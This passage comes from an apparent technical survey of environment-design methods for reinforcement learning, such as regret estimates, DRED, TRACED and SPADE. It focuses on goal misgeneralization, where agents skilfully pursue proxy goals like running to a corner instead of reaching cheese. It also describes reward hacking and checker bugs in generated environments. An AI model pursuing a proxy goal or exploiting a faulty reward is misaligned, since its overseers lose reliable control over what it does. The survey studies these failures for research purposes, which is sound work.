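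Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the state of the car and redraws the ice from its true odds, given the agent's experience so far. The agent learns from the reward and next state in this simulator, so its decisions suit the true odds even though it practises on unusually icy roads.

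The comparison between SAMPLR and robust PLR with true odds comes close to isolating the value of choosing difficult ice. The two scored the same under normal conditions, but with 40% ice SAMPLR led by 120 points. Under the true odds, only about one track in 2,100 has that much ice or more, so agents hardly ever practise on such tracks unless the training method selects them. However, SAMPLR requires the designer to know the true odds, which UED was meant to make unnecessary.

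### Memorized levels and missing patterns

Part of replay's benefit on a fixed set of levels may be that it discourages memorization, which has little to do with worst cases. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the current level from the activity inside the agent's network. The classifier was right 49% of the time for agents that had trained on all levels equally and 35% of the time for agents trained with PLR. A network that predicts returns very accurately on a training level may have memorized it, and PLR stops choosing levels where the prediction error is small. However, less memorization isn't enough for good transfer. When Garcin and colleagues selected levels directly for being hard to identify, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19%, but the agents had the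 worst test scores of all.

In Miner, one of the games where PLR did not help, adding training levels did not raise PLR's test scores. The agents did well on the mix of levels PLR had selected and worse on the full training set. Garcin and colleagues measure this with the shift-induced gap, the agent's average return under the curriculum's weights minus its average return with all training levels weighted equally. An agent that averages 0.8 on its curriculum and 0.5 on the full set has a gap of 0.3. In Miner, the gap roughly equalled the amount by which PLR trailed uniform sampling on the training set.

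The danger is greater when an algorithm generates new levels. Garcin and colleagues built a gridworld in which green moss tends to grow near the goal and lava tends to lie far from it, so a good agent explores mossy areas first. The simulator can place moss and lava anywhere, and most of the levels it can produce lack this pattern or reverse it. Domain randomization, robust PLR and ACCEL all generated levels without regard to the pattern. Their agents did badly on 512 sample levels with the pattern and on held-out levels of the same kind.

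DRED (data-regularized environment design) trains a generative model on the 512 sample levels and uses it to produce similar ones. Its agents earned 1.2 times the return of the best competing baseline on held-out levels. On rare levels that still followed the pattern, they solved twice as many as agents trained with domain randomization, the next-best method, which beat robust PLR and ACCEL. On levels with nine times the area, they solved three times as many as the next-best baseline.

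Starting ACCEL from the 512 samples did not fix it, because its random edits soon destroyed the pattern. A variant that used the same kind of edits but introduced the edited levels gradually did much better, second only to the full method. The experiment favours DRED, since the designer supplies examples of the target and the other generators ignore them. It also shows that regret can lead an agent to practise on difficult levels unrelated to the task it will face.

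### Newer estimates against domain randomization

Research since 2025 has tried to repair the estimates. TRACED, the method of Cho and colleagues, adds a second error to PVL:

estimated regret = PVL + α × average transition-prediction error,

where α is a weight. The new term measures how badly a learned model predicts what the agent will observe next. TRACED also gives a level a bonus, called co-learnability, if the estimated regret on other replayed levels fell after the agent trained on it. The table gives average solved rates on the twelve held-out mazes for ten agents per method, along with training times.

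| | 10,000 updates | 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 23% in 6 hours | 41% in 12 hours |
| Robust PLR | 45% in 15 hours | 65% in 32 hours |
| ACCEL | 54% in 13 hours | 60% in 27 hours |
| TRACED | 66% in 14 hours | not reported |

For roughly equal training time, TRACED solved 66% and domain randomization solved 41%. The gap comes mostly from winding layouts. After 20,000 updates, domain randomization solved 10% of attempts at Maze, robust PLR 52%, and ACCEL 59%. These three methods did about equally well on Four Rooms, and domain randomization had the highest average of the three in both corridor mazes. In mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, domain randomization solved 2%, while robust PLR and ACCEL solved about 20%. TRACED solved 27% with half as many updates.

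Cho and colleagues did not tune domain randomization well. They took nearly all their settings from existing code, halved the number of parallel simulators in the maze experiments, and tuned only the two weights that belong to TRACED. Their result and the tie Rutherford and colleagues found on held-out mazes come from different code and test sets, so neither refutes the other. But a large lead over an untuned control is weak evidence about how much selecting levels contributes.

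It is also unclear whether TRACED's gain comes from measuring regret better. In a smaller experiment with five agents per method, ACCEL solved 49% of attempts and TRACED solved 70%. Prediction error alone gave 65%, and co-learnability alone gave 40%. Prediction error is high on levels the model has not yet learned to predict, so the method may work partly by favouring unfamiliar levels. On JaxNav with several robots, TRACED did about as well as SFL and better than robust PLR, in runs a fifth as long as the original ones.

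Mead and colleagues argue that PVL looks for the wrong kind of surprise. It rewards levels where the agent does better than expected, while hard levels are mostly those where it does worse. Their estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), compares how promising an episode looked at its best with how it turned out. Let Yₘ be the discounted reward collected in the m steps after time t, plus the discounted value predicted at the end of those steps. The estimate over n steps is

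max(Y₀, …, Yₙ) − Yₙ.

MNA averages this over different n and all starting times t. Suppose an agent expects a return of 0.5 at the start of a maze and 0.8 halfway through, then runs out of time and gets 0. The estimate from the start over the whole episode is 0.8, because the agent seems to have lost a good position. PVL gives the same episode a score of 0 if λ is close to 1.

MNA improved both PLR and ACCEL in ordinary mazes. In mazes with a key and a locked door, PLR did extremely poorly with PVL or MaxMC, but with MNA it was the best of the methods that don't use a learned generator. SFL also did poorly there. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability depends only on whether the agent reached the goal, not on earlier steps such as finding the key. SFL's success in JaxNav therefore doesn't show that p(1 − p) is the right score for every task.

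In Mead and colleagues' experiments, a learned generator that built the whole maze in advance trained worse agents than every other method, including domain randomization, which has no adversary. This was probably because the generator's mazes lacked variety. DEGen, which builds the maze as the agent explores, avoided this problem. It had the best results in key-and-door mazes, and its lead grew with grid size. But it takes about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL, and comparisons by number of updates don't account for this extra time.

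Unlike the maze studies, the experiments on four-legged robots include domain randomization restricted to easy levels as a control. On every robot except Barkour, this control's success rate on held-out terrain was within two percentage points of robust PLR's, so estimating regret added almost nothing beyond limiting difficulty. On Barkour, robust PLR clearly beat the control but did worse than the terrain curriculum, which doesn't estimate regret.

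## Do agents keep pursuing the intended goal in unfamiliar environments?

The comparisons so far score an agent by its return, which can be low for two different reasons. The agent may have lost its skill, or it may be skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. For example, suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, and is then put in a maze where the cheese is somewhere else. If the mouse gets stuck in a dead end, it has lost some of its skill, but if it takes the shortest route to the empty corner, it navigates as well as before and has learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

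Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, which calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training levels but not in some new ones. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated such failures in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They consider such failures potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

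A goal here describes an agent's behaviour, and the network doesn't have to represent it internally. Langosco and colleagues count a policy as misgeneralizing if it earns little reward and its behaviour looks more like that of a policy pursuing some reward function than that of a policy pursuing nothing.

The maze experiments with PAIRED, robust PLR and ACCEL were very unlikely to reveal an agent that had learned to run to one corner instead of to the goal. The goal's position could vary between mazes, so such an agent would have failed in training.

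### Levels that separate the two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) examines whether an adversary that maximizes regret would prevent goal misgeneralization. It treats the true goal and the proxy goal as two reward functions on the same levels, and sorts the levels by whether pursuing the proxy reduces the agent's true reward.

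A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so training on such mazes never discourages corner-seeking. A maze where walls cut off the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because every policy earns zero reward under the true goal.

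A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible true return. Most mazes with reachable cheese away from the corner are C-distinguishing for some C, because a mouse can satisfy the proxy goal by running to the corner and staying there.

Goal misgeneralization is most likely when almost none of the training levels are distinguishing, and it does the most harm when almost all of the deployment levels are.

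### Two theorems about near-optimal agents

Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues study policies that come within a tolerance ε of it. Their first theorem is about average return, which domain randomization maximizes, and assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment, where its true return is more than βC below the best possible.

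The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level and, on each distinguishing level, does so in a way that incurs a high loss. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing levels. Since distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, its average loss is at most α, and therefore at most ε.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret, the smallest value that any policy can achieve for its largest regret over Θ. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of this value, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best possible for any mix of levels from Θ. The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole level. One policy can then act optimally on every level, so the minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on average over any mix of levels.

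Suppose the mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and every maze is solvable. Suppose also that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and 90% of deployment mazes.

| | Average return in training | Average return in deployment | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.02, training on average return may stop at either policy, since their average returns of 0.99 and 1 differ by less than the tolerance. An adversary that maximizes regret would train the corner-seeking mouse only on mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is 1, fifty times the tolerance. Any policy that meets the minimax-regret standard earns at least 0.98 in deployment.

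If the share α of training mazes that are distinguishing is above ε, this rules out a mouse that always ignores distant cheese, but not one that sometimes does. For example, if 5% of training mazes are distinguishing, a mouse that ignores the cheese in 40% of them loses only 0.02 on average. With the same habit, it loses 0.36 on average in deployment.

The theorems differ partly because they apply the same tolerance to different quantities. A policy can fail completely on 2% of levels and still have an average return within 0.02 of the best, but if its largest regret is within 0.02 of zero, it must be nearly optimal on every level in Θ. The second standard is much harder to reach, and the regret theorem doesn't show that training reaches it. The theorem also doesn't use any property of proxy goals. It applies the general minimax-regret guarantee to a particular kind of failure, since a policy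 that is nearly optimal on every level has lost neither its skill nor its goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse. Any policy within ε of the best return for every possible mix of levels from Θ is also within ε of minimax regret, even if another training method found it. If the adversary only finds levels whose regret is within δ of the largest, the bound on the agent's shortfall grows from ε to ε + δ.

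The guarantee weakens further when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose Θ also contains the earlier pair of mazes with locking doors, so every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 on one of the two. A mouse can then ignore distant cheese half the time in ordinary, fully visible mazes and still satisfy minimax regret exactly, because its regret there is only 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add this gap to their bound and suggest removing it with the kind of round-by-round refinement that ReMiDi approximates.

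### Three grid worlds

The experiments use worlds of 13 by 13 tiles, about a quarter of which are walls, and the agent sees the whole grid. In each world, one generator produces mostly non-distinguishing levels and another produces mostly distinguishing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on a mixture of the two, with a mixing weight α between 0.00001 and 0.1, and tested them on distinguishing levels.

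| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Rare training level and test level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | cheese in the corner | cheese on a random tile |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | open chests, using one key each | collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

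Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy goal until α was around 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, but only until it was 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun, so the necessary share evidently depends on the task.

To check that these agents hadn't lost their skill, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored them on the proxy goal, which the researchers never used as a training reward. Agents that scored low on the true goal in distinguishing levels scored high on the proxy goal, and they still performed well in non-distinguishing levels.

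Agents trained with Robust PLR and ACCEL usually pursued the intended goal at lower shares of distinguishing levels (α) than agents trained with domain randomization. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods generalized correctly at an α of 1%, and some did at lower values. In most cases, their level buffers contained a much larger share of distinguishing levels than the generator produced.

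ACCEL did best when it measured regret against the exact best return, which an algorithm computed by solving each level. Its agents were then highly robust in all three worlds at every positive α in the experiment. In Cheese in the Corner, training lasted 200 million steps, with a new level for roughly every 128 steps, so domain randomization drew about 1.6 million mazes. At an α of 1%, about 16,000 of these were distinguishing, yet the agents trained with domain randomization still failed. At the lowest α, ACCEL's generator supplied only about 16 distinguishing mazes, but edits to the walls and the starting tile could turn each one into many more mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

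ACCEL also used more computation, since playing levels without learning from them roughly doubled its training time. But longer training alone didn't close the gap. In Cheese on a Dish, domain randomization gradually overcame the failure at an α of 0.1% when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower values of α, it still performed worse after 1,500 million steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

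Adversaries that minimized return did not help. In Cheese in the Corner, for most values of α, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels they stored, compared with about 18% of the levels from the usual generator. Agents trained with these adversaries failed even on non-distinguishing levels.

Even the successful agents sometimes failed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one maze and moved the cheese to each of 122 positions. Agents trained with higher values of α or stronger methods found the cheese in more positions, but some agents had blind spots, scattered tiles where they failed to collect it. The agents with blind spots had not come close to minimizing their largest regret.

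### Keys that look like success

The main exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret from the best return the agent had achieved on a level. With this estimate, ACCEL's adversary also didn't favour distinguishing levels.

The estimate fails because it measures regret against the agent's best return so far instead of the best possible return. An agent that wanders around collecting keys seldom opens all three chests quickly by chance, since chests are much rarer than in its usual training levels. Its best return so far is therefore low, and the level appears to have little regret. If the best possible return is 3 and the agent usually gets 1, the true regret is 2, but if the agent's best score is 1.2, the estimate is only 0.2. A level where the agent has once scored 3 and now averages 2.5 gets an estimate of 0.5, so it takes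 priority.

The agent's habit thus makes it harder to find the levels that would correct it. ACCEL probably suffered more than robust PLR because it creates new levels by editing the highest-scoring ones, so it produced more of the wrong levels. Using exact regret removed the problem, so the fault lies in the regret estimate. Mead and colleagues designed their 2026 estimate to find hard levels that the usual estimates miss, so it is a natural candidate for this task.

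### When the generator never moves the cheese

Setting α to zero tests what happens when the generator proposes only mazes with the cheese in the corner. A corner-seeking mouse has no regret on any of these mazes, so robust PLR can't help by selecting among them.

ACCEL's edits could supply what the generator leaves out. In the main experiments, they changed the walls and the starting tile but never the position of the cheese, and ACCEL also failed at zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried three other editing methods, each making twelve small edits per level. These methods worked as follows in Cheese in the Corner.

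| Version of ACCEL | What happens to the cheese | Can it move the cheese out of the corner when α = 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (main experiments) | stays where it was | no |
| Constant | the last edit puts it on a random tile with probability α, otherwise in the corner | no |
| Binomial | each edit has a 1 in 12 chance of repositioning it by the same rule | no |
| Unrestricted | the last edit puts it on a random tile | yes |

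Only the unrestricted version prevented goal misgeneralization when α was zero. With either measure of regret, it filled its memory with distinguishing levels regardless of what the generator produced. At positive values of α, the constant version did worse than the main one. When the constant version edits one of the rare mazes with the cheese away from the corner, the last edit nearly always moves the cheese back to the corner, so these useful mazes don't multiply. The binomial version doesn't move the cheese about 35% of the time, and it did moderately well.

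This is the most direct evidence on whether worst-case training keeps an agent's goal intact beyond its environment space. Formally, Θ contained mazes with the cheese on any open tile, so the second theorem covered the test levels. But the adversary can train the agent only on levels that the generator and the edits can produce. If neither can move the cheese, corner-seeking is optimal in every maze the agent can train on. A corner-seeking mouse then has a largest regret of zero over those mazes, so its policy is minimax-regret optimal there even though it ignores the cheese.

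The unrestricted edits worked because they added the missing mazes to the environment space, so the result doesn't show transfer beyond that space. The adversary still contributed a good deal. The designer had to recognize that the cheese might move and allow an edit that moves it, but didn't have to foresee that the mouse would learn to go to the corner or work out how many mazes would prevent this.

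### Partial coverage

A designer may vary the cheese's position during training, but not enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by placing the cheese only within a square region around the corner when generating distinguishing levels, then testing the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Regret-based methods increased the share of these restricted levels in training, and in some cases their agents pursued the cheese throughout the maze. Agents trained with domain randomization did badly for every region size.

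Earlier experiments without an adversary gave mixed results. Langosco and colleagues enlarged the region where the goal could appear during training in their maze game, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that this worked more easily in CoinRun, where agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

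In these successes, the agents did transfer the goal to positions that never occurred in training, but minimax regret doesn't explain why. If the cheese is always within three tiles of the corner, a mouse can learn to go to that region and look for cheese there. This policy can have zero regret in training and still fail when the cheese is across the maze. Extending the region beyond the corner rules out the simplest proxy goal, going to the corner, but not this slightly more complicated one, which fits the training levels as well as the intended goal does. Which of the two the agent learns depends on which its network and training algorithm favour.

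### What decides between goals that fit equally well

How a level is presented to the agent can affect which goal it pursues. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent observes several grids of zeros and ones, each marking the position of one thing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish's grid six times and included the cheese's only once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they gave the dish a single grid too, even domain randomization was somewhat robust at low values of α. Extra copies made agents trained with domain randomization much more likely to pursue the dish, but left the performance of the regret-based methods roughly the same. The 1% threshold in this environment therefore depends partly on how the researchers encoded the dish.

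A similar conflict can arise between colour and shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding attempts where the red line blocked the way, the agent chose the gem, which matched the original goal's colour, 89% of the time. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more in its mazes, so a designer can't assume that the same feature will always dominate.

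Brown and Young trained agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in new mazes. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs held out from the fitting. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, and an established preference for one feature could keep an agent from learning a preference for another.

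That persistence may matter for environment design, although Brown and Young didn't use an adversary. If an agent trains for a long time before the adversary first finds a level that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, the agent might already strongly prefer the proxy. Later levels would then have to overcome that preference as well as teach the intended goal.

Language models can also earn reward in training but behave differently elsewhere. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately prepared a small model so that further training on questions with one label reduced its accuracy on identical questions with another label from 40% to zero.

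### The reward in rare levels

All these results depend on the reward being correct in distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and note that reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. A programmer who has seen cheese only in the corner might write a rule that rewards the mouse for reaching the corner. Moving the cheese wouldn't expose the mistake, because the mouse would still get its full reward at the corner and have zero regret.

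An adversary that maximizes regret can amplify a rare error in the reward just as it amplifies a rare correct signal. Suppose that in one maze in 100,000, a programming error gives a reward of 10 for bumping into a certain wall, while the cheese gives 1 as usual. Domain randomization would hardly ever train on such mazes. But a mouse that goes for the cheese in them has a regret of 9 under the faulty reward, so an adversary that could calculate regret exactly would keep choosing them until the mouse learned to bump into the wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that future methods treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite that uncertainty.

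Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to a different part of this approach, its use of regret. They argue that regret doesn't separate a mediocre result from a disaster because it compares an agent with the best possible policy, and they list Abdel Sadek and colleagues' study among those that use regret this way. They propose two other reference points. One is the value of what would happen with no agent. The other, usually far lower, is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a Minecraft city being replaced by randomly scattered blocks.

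Suppose such a city would be worth 80 without an agent and 100 with the best agent, and random blocks are worth nothing. An agent with a regret of 15 improves the city to 85. A regret of 30 leaves it at 70, which is modest damage, and a regret of 95 leaves it at 5, with nearly all its value destroyed. To tell whether an agent did harm, we have to compare the result with the city's value without an agent. The objection matters most for tasks where some regret is unavoidable and for agents like those in the experiments, which fell well short of near-zero regret. It matters less for an agent with almost no regret on any level, since that agent can do little damage by either measure.

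If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, the agent can't learn the difference from reward. It might instead ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested this in CoinRun by letting the agent ask whenever its probabilities over actions were too evenly spread. Performance improved even when the agent asked very rarely. But the agent seldom asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. It mostly asked after passing the coin and reaching the wall at the far right.

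## Does making the environment space wider solve the problem?

With unrestricted edits, the mouse kept pursuing the cheese because the edits added the missing mazes to Θ. A designer could add environments on a much larger scale, until Θ includes almost everything the agent might encounter. The first attempts to do this used very large simulated worlds, and more recent ones use programs written by language models.

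### Billions of games in one simulator

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a 3D simulator from DeepMind in which the goal varies as well as the layout. Each task combines a world, a game and the policies of any other players. The world is a landscape of tiles and ramps with movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. The game gives each player a goal, a logical formula that combines simple conditions, such as holding the yellow sphere or seeing the opponent, from a set of about 200. Stooke and colleagues estimate that XLand has more than 10^16 landscapes on a grid of 9 by 9 tiles and more than 10^37 two-player games. The agent receives its own goal as an input, so one policy can attempt a game it has never played.

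Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the agent and a control policy that acts at random each play a candidate task ten times before the agent trains on it. The algorithm accepts the task only if the control scores low and the agent usually beats it but rarely scores high. This filter is closer to SFL's selection by learnability than to a search for the highest regret. Stooke and colleagues also chose not to judge agents by their worst task, because one impossible task would keep every agent's worst score at zero.

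The final agent earned some reward on 95% of 11,746 held-out tasks, and the researchers found that the rest were impossible even for people. This is a low bar, since a single time step of success counts. On 42 hand-written tasks, including hide and seek and capture the flag, the agent's average return was 585. An agent earns one point for each time step its goal holds, up to 900, so this was at least 65% of the best possible return. In a separate experiment, removing selection lowered the agent's tenth-percentile score on held-out tasks by about 65%.

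XLand's formulas can express hide and seek, so most of these tests are at grade 1, meaning that the space contains them but the researchers kept them out of training. The controls, gadgets and types of object never change.

DeepMind's next version added rules for the agent to discover. The Adaptive Agents Team (2023) gives an example in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, where a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come close together and a purple cube appears. The agent, AdA, has to discover some of the rules by experiment because they are hidden from it. In training, AdA gets up to six attempts at a task and keeps its memory when the world resets between them. Its network weights stay fixed during tests, so later attempts involve no further training, although the team uses "zero-shot" only for the first attempt.

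The space has over 10^40 tasks, from which the team drew a pool of 25 billion. A version of robust PLR that scored each task by AdA's last attempt clearly beat uniform sampling from the pool. It also beat a simpler filter like XLand's, especially when AdA had many attempts, though each comparison rests on a single training run. On 1,000 held-out tasks, extra attempts improved AdA's score in over 80% of cases. On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players, who complained of lag that may have lowered their scores.

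### Random machines

In XLand the agent always has the same kind of body. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) varies the body too. Its simulator builds two-dimensional scenes out of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent controls every motor and thruster. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Depending on the scene, this can mean walking, grasping, landing a spacecraft or playing pinball.

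The agents trained on random scenes for 5 billion steps and then attempted 74 hand-made levels. Matthews and colleagues state that the training generator could have produced all 74, so this too is a grade 1 test. The agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones. Progress on the large levels was slow and uneven, and the researchers suspect that random scenes with more parts are more often impossible to solve.

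In preliminary experiments, robust PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomization, so Matthews and colleagues selected levels with SFL. They conclude that the established methods tend to fail in a much more diverse space. This complicates widening Θ, because a wider space contains more useless levels, so training depends more on good selection.

### Tasks that don't fit their levels

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in a gridworld with varying instructions. Each task is a small state machine for an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", and each level has up to six rooms with keys, balls, squares and doors. If the generator draws tasks and levels separately, only 2.7% of the pairs are solvable, because a task may, for example, require opening a red door in a level with no doors.

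Agents trained with domain randomization learned almost nothing from these level-task pairs. Robust PLR and ACCEL, which select pairs by regret, filled their memories with solvable ones, and their agents scored around 90% on 150 hand-designed pairs. When the generated tasks instead used only objects present in the level, 83.4% of the pairs were solvable, and domain randomization caught up at about 91.6%. Almost all the benefit of regret-based selection had come from avoiding impossible pairs.

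These scores are interquartile means, which discard the best and worst quarters of the results before averaging. They therefore leave out total failures, including any pairs that every method fails, if these failures make up less than a quarter of the results.

It is unclear why the same methods worked here and not in Kinetix, but one possible reason is the reward. In the gridworld, every failure gets a reward of 0, so impossible pairs show no regret. Kinetix also gives small rewards for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together and a penalty for touching red. Returns on an impossible level can therefore vary between attempts, and this variation could be counted as regret in an estimate.

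ACCEL could also build the whole curriculum from one-room levels with a single object and a one-step task, but it had to make several edits at once. Performance fell by about 40% when each new level-task pair differed from its parent by a single edit, perhaps because a new step in the task often needs a new object in the level.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also tested widening directly by replacing the simple sequences of instructions used in training with a larger class of tasks that includes those sequences but also allows branching. Robust PLR still beat domain randomization, but solve rates on the same hand-designed pairs were about 35% lower than after training on the sequences alone.

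### Environments written as programs

All these spaces are built from parts that somebody chose. A language model that writes code could do without a list of parts, because a program can describe anything a computer can simulate. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) had a model propose a task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, and then write the code for the world, the reward and the end of the episode. However, they limited the code to one physics simulator and demonstrated the method with a small robot that has six actions.

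Deciding what to generate becomes the hard part when the space is this wide. Faldor and colleagues note that it contains countless learnable tasks that hardly differ, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. OMNI-EPIC therefore uses a language model to judge whether each new task is interesting compared with the most similar earlier ones, and discards it if it isn't. The designer no longer chooses which levels can exist, but the model's tendencies and its judgments of what is interesting now determine which ones the agent sees. OMNI-EPIC also trains a separate specialist for each task, so it supplies tasks but doesn't test zero-shot transfer.

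*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator as well. One language model acts as both designer and agent. The designer writes an environment in Python and a hint, such as a partial solution, and the agent attempts the environment with and without the hint. The designer's reward is the agent's average return with the hint minus its average return without it, which serves as an estimate of regret. If the agent averages 0.9 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the reward is 0.6. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if the agent already solves it without the hint.

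With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored 5.3 points higher on average than the best method with fixed environments, across eight held-out benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. It also raised scores on two tests of tool use, by 5.7 and 13.9 points. The designer didn't write any of these tests, but some program could reproduce each of them, so it is no longer useful to ask whether they lie outside Θ. It is more useful to ask whether the designer wrote anything similar, and the answer depends on the model. Liu and colleagues argue that a model left to itself can't set problems beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its errors. They therefore give the designer documents from a large text collection and a memory of its earlier environments, and found both critical to the results.

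The hint is an imperfect measure of regret. Suppose a program picks a number from 1 to 1,000 and allows one guess. A hint that reveals the number raises the agent's average return from 0.001 to 1, so the designer receives a reward of 0.999 for an environment from which the agent can learn nothing. The opposite error occurs when a task needs a skill that no short hint can convey. The agent then fails with or without the hint, and the designer receives no reward for a task worth practising. The same error occurs in PAIRED when both of its agents fail a solvable maze.

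### Wrong rewards and wrong physics

A program that runs without errors can still reward the wrong thing. In SPADE, each generated environment includes the code that checks the agent's answer. Basic validation discards programs that have invalid syntax or don't run, and Liu and colleagues' training recipe also includes measures against reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing the task.

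The hint itself protects against some errors but makes others worse. If a bug rewards the agent for an empty answer, the agent can exploit it with or without the hint, so the designer gains nothing from the bug. But suppose the checker accepts "0.5" and rejects "1/2", and the hint shows the answer as "0.5". The agent then succeeds with the hint and often fails without it, so the designer is rewarded for the faulty checker and the agent learns to write answers as decimals.

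A learned world model replaces the program with a network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. Θ then consists of the environments the network can generate. Liu and colleagues cite Güzel and colleagues (2025), who applied prioritized level replay to episodes generated by such a model. Matthews and colleagues see these models as a possible route to training limited only by computing power.

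The agent trains in an environment that includes the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a locked door opens after three pushes, the agent can learn to push three times. An adversary that maximizes regret can amplify such errors, just as it can amplify errors in the reward.

Some direct evidence on language models as simulators comes from a test of GenEnv, a 2025 method in which a language model makes up the response to each action and decides whether the agent succeeded. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GenEnv with training on the original tasks in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The held-out success rate was 61.9% for agents trained with GenEnv and 61.4% for agents trained on the original tasks, a difference well within the noise. Huang and colleagues designed a competing method, so they had no reason to show GenEnv at its best.

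### Reshaping environments that already work

Huang and colleagues' method, EnvHarness, changes what happens around the original simulator and its checker without modifying either. Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on the desk. One change hides the mug in a closed drawer before the agent starts. Another shortens the description of the room, so the agent has to explore. A third joins two tasks into one long episode.

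A language model chooses the changes. It reads the agent's attempts at a task, diagnoses a weakness, and writes a change that targets it. It then has the agent try the new version several times and rejects changes that make the task trivial or impossible. The model resembles an adversary, but it is instructed to aim for a moderate success rate rather than the largest regret.

In the main experiments, the agent's network doesn't change. The system extracts written advice, called skills, from the agent's attempts and gives it to the agent for the held-out tasks. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld. The first four rows use one language model and the last two use a smaller one trained with reinforcement learning, so only comparisons within each group are meaningful.

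| | In-distribution tasks | Out-of-distribution tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 62.6% | 60.7% |
| Skills from the original tasks | 63.3% | 61.4% |
| Skills from GenEnv | 63.3% | 61.9% |
| Skills from EnvHarness | 66.2% | 70.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on the original tasks | 81.4% | 89.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on EnvHarness tasks | 87.9% | 88.8% |

Written advice raised scores on out-of-distribution tasks by 9.0 points, the largest gain in the study. The gain is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With reinforcement learning, scores rose only on in-distribution tasks and fell by 0.8 points on out-of-distribution ones. The best evidence for transfer therefore doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, the kind of training the rest of the field uses.

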